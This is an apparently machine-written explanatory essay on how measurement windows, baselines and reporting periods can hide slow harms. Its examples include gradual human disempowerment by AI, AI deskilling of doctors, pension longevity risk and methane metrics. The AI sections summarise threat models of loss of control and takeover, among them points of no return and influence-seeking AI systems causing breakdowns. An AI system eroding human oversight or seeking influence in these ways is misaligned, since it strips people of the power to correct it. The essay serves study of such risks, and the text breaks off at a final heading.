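# How the length of the measurement window hides slow AI catastrophes in risk metrics

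## What a measurement window is, and how slow harm falls outside it

A measurement window is the span of time or the unit within which people total harm before they judge it. Risk metrics might cover deaths in a year, losses in one incident, or damage in one conversation with a chatbot. Harm that arrives quickly usually falls within a single window, but slow harm can spread over many windows, with too little in each for anyone to act on.

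Suppose a government keeps an index of human control over its own administration, much of which now runs on artificial intelligence (AI). The index starts at 100 and loses 3% of its value every year. Officials have an alarm that sounds if the index falls by 5% or more in a year. It never sounds, even though the index is near 50 after 23 years. An alarm that sounds when the index falls 10% below its starting level would go off in year four, even though its threshold is twice as high.

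| Year | Index | Fall since last year | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 94.1 | 3% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 91.3 | 3% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 88.5 | 3% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 73.7 | 3% | 26.3% |
| 23 | 49.6 | 3% | 50.4% |

Both alarms use the same yearly readings, so the problem here is what officials compare each reading with, not annual reporting.

No government has such an index, but the decline it stands for is a serious worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces people in the work and decisions those systems now depend on. This could happen without any AI seizing power, and the paper argues that the loss could become effectively irreversible while the economy still looked healthy by the usual measures. Control in this sense comes in degrees.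 *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and people can keep that ability in some matters while they lose it in others.

### Four kinds of window

The word "window" can refer to four different settings of a metric, and slow harm gets past each of them in its own way.

The *event window* sets how quickly harm must occur to count as one event. Suppose a planner counts something as a catastrophe only if it kills at least a million people within five years. A process that kills 150,000 people a year for twenty years kills three million, but no more than 750,000 in any five-year period, so the planner doesn't count it. Some definitions imply a short event window without stating one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the word catastrophe for "a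 single decisive event" and not for a series of lesser events, however much harm they add up to. The paper also describes an accumulative kind of risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

The *reporting period* is how long a metric accumulates before it restarts from zero. Each restart removes the earlier injuries from a slow harm's total. It can also split a fast harm across two periods. If a failure injures 600 people in November and December and another 600 in January and February, the annual figures show 600 for each year, and neither would trigger an inquiry that requires 1,000. A rolling total covering the latest twelve months would catch that failure, but not a harm that injures 600 people every year.

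A *forecast horizon* is the date by which an outcome must have happened for the forecast to include it. Someone who is certain that people will lose control in 2045 should answer 0% when asked for the probability that this happens by 2040, even if the decline leading to it has already begun.

The *baseline* is what people compare the present with, such as last year, the previous model or a fixed date. The 5% alarm had a baseline that moved down with the index, so each year's comparison left out earlier declines. Fisheries scientists call this mistake a shifting baseline. Experts who treat the state of a fishery at the start of their careers as normal can judge a badly depleted stock to be healthy.

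A fixed baseline also has problems. The 10% alarm goes off in year four and keeps sounding for the next nineteen years, whatever officials conclude about the fall. Part of the fall may be welcome, since few people want clerks to do sums by hand again. Someone also has to choose the starting point, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they worry about lack an external reference point for measuring how well those systems serve people.

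### Flows and stocks

Economic statistics distinguish between flows and stocks. A flow measure counts what happens during a period, such as deaths per year, while a stock measure gives the level of something at a moment. The United Nations' *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 handbook for national accounts, explains that a stock results from all the flows that came before it. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Stocks* (2021) describes how this works in a balance sheet, where the closing level is the opening level plus any additions and minus any reductions during the period.

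The share of decisions that people still make is a stock measure, or close to one. It has to be calculated over some period, such as a week or a month, but it doesn't reset to 100 percent each January, which is what matters for slow harm.

Flows can mislead badly about a declining stock. In the example above, the index loses 3.0 points in the first year but only about 1.5 in the twenty-third, because the 3% decline applies to a smaller index each year. An official who reported points lost per year would show steady improvement while the index halved. The stock alone can also mislead, because a single reading of 50 doesn't show whether the index is falling, holding or recovering. Anyone who wants to act on that reading needs the flow as well.

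### The threshold rule

A short piece of arithmetic covers most of these cases. Let harm arrive at a constant rate *h*, and let an alarm sound when the harm within a window of length *W* reaches a threshold *T*. As long as the harm lasts at least as long as the window, each full window holds *h × W* of it. So the alarm sounds only if

*h × W ≥ T*.

If the harm continues for a duration *D*, the total harm is *h × D*. The alarm condition does not include this total, so the total can grow without limit and never trigger the alarm.

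Suppose software at a benefits agency wrongly refuses 400 claims a year, and 1,000 wrong refusals within one window trigger an inquiry. With a one-year window, the count never passes 400, so after 30 years the agency has wrongly refused 12,000 claims without an inquiry. The shortest window that would trigger one is the threshold *T* divided by the yearly harm *h*, or 1,000 / 400 = 2.5 years.

A longer window helps only if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the agency moves to a ten-year window and, for consistency, raises the threshold to 10,000. The count is now 4,000, which falls short by the same proportion as before. Similarly, the index falls by 26% over ten years, but ten successive falls of 5% would come to 40%, so an alarm that officials had scaled up to match the old standard would still not go off.

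Long windows can also hide fast harm if people average over them. An index that holds steady for nine years and then drops by 20% in the tenth has fallen by an average of about 2% a year over the decade. That average looks milder than the slow decline, even though the sudden drop is the case that calls for an urgent response.

The rule also applies to windows that are not spans of time. If the window is a single conversation, a harm too small to notice within it can be large across a million conversations. Real harm does not arrive at a constant rate, and telling a slow decline from ordinary variation requires separate statistical methods.

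### Three problems that people confuse

Writers on slow catastrophe often run together three different problems. They need separating because a longer window does not help with all of them.

A sudden event can have a small probability each year that adds up over many years. Let *p* be the hazard rate, meaning the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at least once, is whatever remains:

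1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

*100-Year Flood* (2010), a handout from the US Geological Survey, gives a house on land with a 1% yearly chance of flooding a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. Over a century, the chance is 63%. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which isn't always true of rivers. The handout has examples of dams that made floods smaller and urban development that made them larger. But the formula doesn't require anything to build up in the world, and the house may be as dry in year 29 as it was in year one. The total risk grows because the house is exposed for more years, so a longer forecast horizon is enough to show it.

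Damage can also build up slowly with no chance involved. Suppose an aquifer holds 1,000 units of water, and each year a town pumps out 50 while rain puts back 20. The aquifer loses 30 units a year and runs dry in a little over 33 years. If the town forbids a net loss of more than 40 units in any one year, it never breaks its rule. The flood formula doesn't apply here, because no event has a yearly probability and the losses add up from year to year. The town needs to use a longer window or, more simply, measure the water level.

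The ability to correct course can disappear before anyone measures any harm. For example, suppose an AI system runs a payments office without error, and the office would need 40 trained people to do the work by hand if the system failed. The office starts with 100 such people and loses 10 a year. After six years it has exactly 40, after seven it has too few to do without the AI, and after ten it has none. The system fails in year fifteen. Until then the office misses no payments, so a count of missed payments would be zero whether the window was one year or fourteen. Changing the window would not reveal the loss of trained people, because the count doesn't measure it.

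In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo applies this idea to AI as a whole. Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. That could come years before any AI holds political power. In one scenario, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow things down. Kokotajlo allows that they might also lose influence gradually over several years, rather than on a single day.

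Doctors have begun to test whether backup skills fade this way. AI tools help them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during bowel examinations. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which the tools raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The review also covers a before-and-after study in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% once AI use had become routine. A hospital that tracked only assisted examinations could easily miss that decline while recording higher detection rates.

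That drop comes from a single study whose design cannot rule out other causes, and a later trial did not find one. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, not a significant change. The less experienced doctors did better with the tool and showed no significant gain or loss once it was gone. This is decent evidence against a quick loss of skill but weaker evidence against a slow one, because the trial's own measurement window was short, with less than a year on average between the experienced doctors' examinations before AI and those after it. Sánchez's advice to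 measure assisted and unassisted performance separately seems right whichever result holds up.

Real cases can combine gradual change with sudden harm. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market collapsed in minutes but the move to automated high-frequency trading had taken years. Slow erosion of this sort can raise the hazard rate of a sudden event. If the yearly probability climbs by one percentage point a year, from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one event within the ten years is 43%, compared with just under 10% if the yearly probability stays at 1%.

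### Why people use short windows

There are practical reasons for using short windows. A minister can answer for what happened last year much better than for a trend that began several ministers earlier. Annual figures also suit budgeting, since most business and government accounting covers complete years, as the United Nations chapter notes. The chapter adds that an accounting period can in principle be any length, but incidental factors influence the figures for very short periods, and very long periods do not adequately show the changes under way. A full year also evens out seasonal variation. For day-to-day decisions, such as how many crews an emergency service should put on tonight, a thirty-year total is no help.

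Data is also scarce. USGS's *Recurrence intervals and 100-year floods* gives ten years of records as the minimum for estimating how often a river floods, and thirty as preferable. Even thirty years of records may mislead. According to the same handout, floods of a size that comes about once every ten years on average have arrived 4 to 28 years apart on the Embarras River in Illinois. Anyone who had watched the river only during the 28-year gap would have thought it fairly safe. Companies replace their AI systems too often to leave decades of comparable records, so a long window on AI harm would have to rely more on modelling than on counts of past harm.

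The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to very long windows on different grounds. To give humanity even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, people would have to bring the risk of extinction below two in a million per century and keep it there. Many of those who work on such risks put this century's figure at 15 to 20%. A tiny change in cumulative probability can therefore hide an enormous change in the hazard rate. Thorstad also points out that people today can do something about risk in nearby centuries but very little about risk a million centuries from now.

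This objection is a good one when each period brings a separate chance of disaster, as in Thorstad's model of extinction, but it is weaker when damage accumulates. A town that pumps less water this year will still have the saved water in year 33, so what people do in the present window partly determines the level at which every later window starts.

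## Gradual disempowerment: the loss of human influence without a single disaster

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their institutions without a disaster. They first explain why economies, cultures and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They put more weight on a second reason, that these institutions can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology needs living believers. Even a dictator who doesn't care about the public's welfare has to keep most people fed, trained and more or less cooperative.

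If machines can do the work, the people in charge no longer need the public's cooperation. People's deliberate attempts to influence institutions also become weaker, because a strike loses its force once an employer can quickly replace the strikers with machines. An institution as a whole could stop serving the public even if each of its AI systems did exactly what its owner asked.

### The economy

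In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of gross domestic product for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by making things and spend it on things they want, so production roughly follows human wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this cycle, mainly through competition. A company that insists on human judgement in its investments and purchasing will lose to one that lets faster software decide. Human skill can decline even before the technology arrives, since students and employers have little reason to invest in abilities they expect machines to take over.

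Little of this would show in the headline figures. If an economy grew by 5% a year while household spending grew by 1%, both would reach a record high every year, but after thirty years households' share of the economy would have fallen from 70% to 22%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer but have less influence. Wages could also mislead, because in the paper's simplified model they rise during early automation and collapse before it is complete, so the yearly figure would look reassuring for some time. The paper also describes a harsher version, absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that still looks wealthy.

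Statisticians already track labour's share of income as well as GDP, and ministers would find it hard to overlook a fall in that share from 60% to 30%. But labour's share wouldn't show how much influence people had over the economy. They might live comfortably on dividends or state payments while software decided what to build and whom to supply.

### Culture and the state

The argument about culture draws on evolutionary biology. Beliefs, customs and works of art spread when people adopt and repeat them, so ideas that help the people who hold them have often done well. Harmful ideas spread too, but one that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which puts a rough limit on the damage. AI could remove that limit, because systems that produce, recommend and respond to cultural content can keep an idea in circulation without a healthy community of people to sustain it.

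Yearly counts of books, songs and films might keep breaking records while humans lose influence over culture. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. A count of works would not show that marginality. Surveys have a different flaw, because culture shapes what people want. If pollsters ask the public each year whether it likes what it reads and watches, last year's output will have helped form the tastes behind the answers, so the baseline moves with the culture. This part of the argument is therefore the hardest to test, and it rests mostly on analogy.

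Governments that live on oil money instead of taxing their citizens, which political scientists call rentier states, can give those citizens less attention. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect, while automated policing and weapons would remove the need for soldiers and officers who might refuse an order. The oil precedent is only suggestive, since Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one.

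An annual report on a state where people had gradually lost influence to AI could look excellent. It could accurately record elections held on schedule, falling crime and petty corruption, rising tax revenue and few deaths. It would leave out whether politicians can still draft or even understand laws without AI advice, and whether voters could force a change of course. Some figures would also become ambiguous. A year without riots may mean that people are content, or that police software predicted every protest and officers stopped each one before it began.

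### How one loss feeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to make up for the failure of another moves the problem instead of solving it. If the economy stops needing workers, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend more on the state while it depended less on them. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would have a good deal of power over what they read. Industries can also use their profits to influence policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

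This interaction also creates a measurement problem. Suppose overall human influence is the product of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. If each falls by 3% in a year, overall influence falls by nearly 9%, but if each has its own alarm set to go off at a 5% fall, none of the alarms would go off.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", but their reasons have much more to do with coordination than with noticing. Companies that profit from replacing people will lobby against limits, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. A better warning system wouldn't remove either obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

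### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe doesn't account for a gradual process like this. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the conventional picture "decisive". In that picture, a single system, far more capable than any person, pursues a goal its designers specified badly and abruptly destroys or cripples humanity. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" picture, in which many AI systems cause smaller harms that interact and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

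Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story about 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars because no government can organise a common response. An analyst who counts harm by event would probably attribute all the deaths to the cyberattack and leave out the years of erosion that made it so deadly. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is even harder to record this way because it doesn't need a final shock, so there may never be an event to count.

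Kasirzadeh treats Ord as a clear example of the decisive view because Ord writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh reads this as a claim about sudden events, which goes slightly beyond what Ord wrote. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's definition from *The Precipice* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which sets no time limit. A slow decline can also have a decisive moment, when it passes Kokotajlo's point of no return. Ord also describes climate change as "a gradual, continuous process". Ord and Kasirzadeh do disagree about whether many lesser events can add up to a catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also treats an existential catastrophe as a type of possible event, but finds that it is not completely clear which events qualify. Someone who assesses risk by listing possible events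 will tend to leave out processes, even if the definition allows them.

The idea of slow failure is older than either paper. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2002 that even a long "whimper" matters for policy, because near-term choices may decide whether it happens. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a version for machine learning in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its first part, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In its second part, patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence come to dominate AI systems and cause sudden breakdowns. The first part applies to risk metrics because an institution that optimises its yearly figures will tend to produce good ones, even if the things it doesn't measure are getting worse.

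### Sahoo's simulation

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put dates on the process. Sahoo assumes a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In this scenario, governments respond to whichever crisis is most visible, because AI-run information systems reward attention. Money and experts move from prevention to emergency response. Officials hand more decisions to AI and gradually lose the ability to question its recommendations.

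Sahoo models human decision-making capacity, *C*, with a simple rule:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused).

Here *D* is the share of decisions about resources that AI makes without human deliberation. Capacity therefore falls by 8% a year when AI makes all of those decisions, and by another 9% from disuse. Below some threshold, rebuilding would cost more than institutions would pay, and Sahoo treats the loss as irreversible. The simulation reaches that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard mitigations, such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems.

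These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Sahoo never gives a value for the threshold, although the dates depend on it. With full delegation and constant disuse, capacity falls by 17% a year, leaving about 6% of the original after fifteen years and 2% after twenty. With the 8% annual erosion alone, about 29% would remain after fifteen years and 19% after twenty.

The rates have weak support as well. Sahoo reasonably draws the 8% partly from work on outsourcing and privatisation. But for what organisations lose when people change roles, Sahoo cites a paper by Leggett that Kulveit and colleagues describe as an argument about corporate capitalism and human welfare. As evidence that complex skills fade by 10 to 20% a month from disuse, Sahoo cites a memory paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The conversion to yearly rates is also odd. A loss of 10% a month compounds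 to 72% a year, yet Sahoo goes from monthly losses of 5 to 20% to a yearly rate of 8 to 12%. The final choice of 9% may be conservative, as Sahoo says, but it doesn't follow from those studies.

Sahoo also looks for the pattern in US federal budgets and reports that inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper gives these sums as about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right for a budget of trillions of dollars. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they don't show what government staff were able to do.

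When Sahoo varies the rates, the time to the threshold ranges from 8 to 50 years. The effect of mitigation also varies, and another part of the paper puts the delay at only 5 to 10 years. The endpoint stays the same throughout, which Sahoo finds significant. This isn't surprising, because the equation has no term for hiring, training or rebuilding, so capacity can only hold steady or fall.

A decline this steep would also show up in a short measurement window. If officials measured capacity every year and set an alarm for a 10% fall, a 17% fall would trigger it in the first year. A government could miss the decline in Sahoo's main case only if it didn't measure capacity at all.

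### Would people notice, and could they correct it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out strikes, revolts, new laws and the resentment people feel when they think someone is taking away a freedom. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into disempowerment without a serious fight. The criticism applies fully to Sahoo's equation, but it is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether institutions might check one another and give reasons for doubting it. However, they say little about organised conflict beyond suggesting that AI policing could prevent it.

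Jedlička's precedents are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. These workers noticed what was happening to them, but the machines spread anyway. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, are a more hopeful example. But their leverage came from the studios' need for writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to shrink.

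Jedlička is more persuasive about differences between countries. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy it, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely. A country that kept its human officials would give its neighbours a baseline that doesn't shift as they decline. The neighbours might not act on the comparison, though, because Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies might be those where people have the least say.

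The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have time to adapt. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects take decades to arrive because organisations must rebuild their routines around it. After Edison's first central power station, electric power took nearly forty years to show clearly in productivity statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor take slow harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust very seriously, but consider them unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

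Slow diffusion gives institutions longer to respond, but it also makes the change within each measurement window smaller, so they have less to respond to. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples fit this pattern. After the sudden Flash Crash of 2010, regulators introduced curbs on trading. Regulation also ended dangerous races to cut costs in steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, where people could see the accidents. With social media, it has been much harder to trace harm to a product, researchers still disagree about the effects, and regulators have been slow to act.

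These precedents are also limited because exploding steamboats didn't weaken the voters and legislators who brought in safety rules. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the people who would have to correct it, so the record of past regulation is good evidence only about the early stages of a decline. Jedlička partly accepts this, and warns that past escapes from technological traps may make survivors overconfident.

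Suppose we change Sahoo's equation slightly to model two government departments that each start with 100 points of human capacity and lose 8% of what they have every year. An independent college trains new staff for the first department, adding back 4 points a year. The second department's own experienced staff train its recruits, so it regains 5% of its remaining capacity each year.

| Year | Trained by an independent college | Trained by the department's own staff |
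|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| 15 | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| 30 | 54.1 | 40.1 |
| 50 | 50.8 | 21.8 |

The department with the college settles at 50 points, while the other keeps falling towards zero. Yet the department without the college looks slightly healthier for the first ten years, and even after fifteen, anyone with ordinary, imprecise data would struggle to tell the two apart. EleutherAI, an AI research group, found something similar in its model of AI oversight, where every good path has a bad path that looks almost the same. An inspector could learn more by asking who trains the staff than by waiting another five years for more figures.

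Real institutions have both kinds of repair, and nobody knows in what proportion. Courts, universities, foreign governments and the press can correct a department from outside, as long as they haven't come to depend on the same AI systems. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that when outside help runs out, people eventually can't undo the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, AI systems included, doesn't want them undone.

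Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't count as permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the authority to overrule the system, the means to replace it and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to show that those options are gone. By this standard, a tax authority that lets AI make every assessment has lost fairly little if it can still dismiss the supplier, staff the office and change the rules. An authority that can do none of those things might still collect the same revenue with the same software.

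## Pension longevity and methane: two older disputes over the length of the window

Actuaries and climate scientists have argued about measurement windows for decades, with far better data than anyone has on human control of institutions. Pension insurers face a slow loss that a rule measuring risk over one year can easily miss. A hundred-year window creates the opposite problem for methane by making a fast harm look small.

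### A one-year rule for a risk that lasts decades

An annuity is a contract under which an insurer pays someone an income until they die. The insurer loses money if its customers live longer than it expected. The main danger, which actuaries call longevity trend risk, is that for decades death rates across the whole population will fall faster than forecast.

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, requires each insurer to hold enough capital to cover a loss it estimates has only a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in the next twelve months. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from the EU insurance authority's online rulebook, defines this amount as the value-at-risk of the insurer's own funds, roughly its assets minus its liabilities, at 99.5% confidence over one year. The same requirement covers market, credit and operational risks, so a common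 period lets an insurer combine longevity risk with the risks of defaults and falling share prices.

A one-year window suits the risk of a stock market crash much better than longevity risk. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 pensioners £10,000 a year each and expects 5% of them to die before the next payment. If only 4.5% die, the 50 extra survivors cost it £500,000, on top of the £95 million it expected to pay. If the insurer counted only that year's payments, longevity risk would look trivial.

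But the low death count may be the start of a trend. If we ignore interest and assume the death rate doesn't change with age, each survivor can expect 19 more payments at a 5% death rate and 21.2 at 4.5%. At the lower rate, the insurer's bill for all later years is about £222 million higher than planned. Real death rates rise with age, which would make the increase smaller, but it would still be far larger than the £500,000.

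One year of deaths wouldn't justify changing the forecast that much. If the insurer moved it only a tenth of the way, to 4.95%, the future bill would still rise by about £29 million.

### Revaluing the whole future every year

Actuaries fit longevity risk into the one-year rule by estimating how far a single year of new information could change expectations of future death rates. Richards, Currie and Ritchie (2013) take this approach in *A Value-at-Risk framework for longevity trend risk*, while accepting that the risk is usually a long-term trend. A small change in the forecast can produce a large loss within the year because the insurer's liabilities include every payment it still expects to make.

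Richards, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Longevity trend risk over limited time horizons*, set out the steps. They fit a statistical model to past deaths, use it to simulate another year of deaths, and add that invented year to the real data. Then they fit the model again and value the pensions using the new forecast. They repeat this 1,000 times. If *V* is the value of the pensions in each run, the extra capital as a percentage is

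(99.5th percentile of *V* / average of *V* − 1) × 100.

If the average is £100 million and the 99.5th percentile is £106 million, the insurer needs 6% more than its best estimate. *A Solvency II-Based Framework for Pricing Structural Longevity Risk* (2026) models a payment whose yearly change in value comes entirely from revised expectations about survival.

The insurer's baseline moves every year, like that of the officials in the opening example, whose index of human control halved without triggering an alarm. Suppose new forecasts add 2% to an insurer's liabilities each year, while its capital could absorb a 5% rise. No single year looks dangerous, but after twenty years the liabilities are 49% higher. Unlike the officials, who could start each year's comparison afresh without making up for the previous decline, the insurer has to charge each increase against its own funds in the year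 it happens and then show that it still has enough capital for the next one.

### What longer windows do to the capital figures

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), which established Solvency II, lets insurers use a period other than one year in their own internal models, provided that policyholders get equivalent protection. Insurers also make business plans over three to five years, and a pension scheme that hopes to pass its obligations to an insurer may care about the price of doing so in ten years. Richards and colleagues apply their method to each of these periods.

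| Purpose | Period | Level of caution | Extra cost from longevity trend risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU solvency rule | 1 year | 99.5th percentile | typically 0–10% |
| Swiss solvency rule | 1 year | average of the worst 1% | typically 0–10% |
| Business planning | 3–5 years | 95th percentile | more than over 1 year at the same percentile |
| Transfer of a pension scheme | 10 years | 90th percentile | at least 4% |

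The ten-year figure can be lower than a one-year figure because it uses a much less cautious percentile. One-year capital also depends on when the pension starts. For a 50-year-old, a pension that starts at 67 needs about twice as much as one that starts immediately.

The longest window is the run-off view, which covers every payment until the last customer dies. *Catastrophe Risk in a Stochastic Multi-Population Mortality Model* (2023) calculates capital this way from 10,000 simulated futures and compares the results with Solvency II's standard formula, which tests an insurer against a 20% fall in death rates. For a portfolio made up mostly of older people, the paper finds that the standard formula may be overly cautious. A short window can therefore be stricter than a long one if it is paired with a more severe shock.

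Results over longer windows also depend more on the choice of model. Richards and colleagues illustrate this with a contract that pays an insurer if pension costs, as forecast 15 years from now, exceed an agreed level. They set that level to give the contract about a 40% chance of paying out under the Lee–Carter model, a widely used way of forecasting death rates. Then they simulate the 15 years with other models fitted to the same Dutch records.

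| Model used to simulate the 15 years | Chance of payout, men | Chance of payout, women |
|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Smoothed two-factor model | 54.8% | 49.5% |
| Smooth trends by age and calendar year | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Smooth trends by age and year of birth | 84.1% | 0.4% |

More simulations wouldn't settle this, because the models make different assumptions about how death rates behave. The records can also change. After the 2011 census, statisticians cut their estimates of how many people over 90 lived in England and Wales, which raised the estimated death rates for earlier years. A longer contract leaves more time for such revisions.

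Yearly revaluation has the opposite weakness, since it can give too much weight to one strange year. Hymans Robertson's *Spotlight on longevity capital models*, a note from a pensions consultancy, found that adding 2020 to data for 1980–2019 sharply increased the capital stress. The size of the stress depends on how volatile past death rates were, and the pandemic made them more volatile. A year with unusually many deaths therefore increased the capital required against the risk of people living longer than expected.

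The EU is now reducing the weight of distant years in another part of the rules, the risk margin. Insurers must set this margin aside in addition to their capital, and it represents the cost of holding capital in every future year until their obligations end. At present the margin is 6% of each year's projected capital requirement, discounted to today's money. From 30 January 2027 the rate will fall to 4.75%, and the weight on each successive year will shrink by 4% until it reaches a floor of one half in year 17. Before discounting, €100 of capital needed in year 30 adds €6 to the margin under the current rules and €2.38 under the new ones. *Quantifying the 2027 Solvency II Risk Margin Reform* (Said and Chaayra, 2026) calculates that the change will cut margins by between 21% and 60%, with the largest cuts for insurers whose capital needs come late.

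Regulators give later years less weight because some risks decline over time, and counting them in full every year can count the same loss twice. A customer who cancels a policy in year three can't cancel it again in year ten. The same weights would be a poor choice for damage that makes later damage more likely, because they would undercount the years in which most of the harm arrived.

### Methane over 20 and 100 years

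Governments that want to add up different greenhouse gases need a common unit, usually global warming potential. This is the total extra heating from a gas over a chosen period after its release, divided by the total from the same mass of carbon dioxide. In the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 2021, methane from fossil fuel leaks scores about 83 over 20 years, 30 over 100 years and 10 over 500. Methane from other sources, such as cattle, scores about 81, 27 and 7.

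The score falls because methane disappears from the atmosphere while much of the carbon dioxide stays. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of that assessment, gives methane's lifetime as 11.8 years. If a puff of methane decays at a steady rate, the share of its heating that has happened by year *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/11.8), or 82% after 20 years and almost 100% after a century. Extending the window from 20 to 100 years adds little more than a fifth to methane's total heating. The score still falls because it divides that heating by carbon dioxide's total, which more than triples over the same extension.

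The choice of window can reverse a decision. Suppose a government has money either to plug a leak of one tonne of fossil methane or to prevent 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Plugging the leak is better over 20 years, because the methane counts as 83 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but worse over 100 years, when it counts as 30. Scientific uncertainty is also large, at about ±11 tonnes on the 100-year figure, but changing the window moves the figure by more than 50 tonnes.

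Gillenwater and Benchimol (2024), in *Which methane GWP value do I use?*, call the IPCC's three standard periods reasonable but arbitrary, since the IPCC could equally have picked 10, 50 and 300 years. They trace the preference for 100 years to the Kyoto Protocol, which fixed that period for countries' mandatory reports. In 2018 governments chose 100 years again for adding up emissions under the Paris Agreement.

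A 20-year window would show methane's near-term damage clearly, but it would leave out most of the later heating from carbon dioxide. Between 15% and 40% of released carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years. Gillenwater and Benchimol conclude that the choice of period depends on policy and ethics, including what people owe to later generations, and that no period is objectively correct. They point out that a country is free to publish totals for both periods. Doing so takes little effort and is worthwhile, but someone still has to decide what to do when the two totals favour different projects.

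### Counting changes in the rate of emissions

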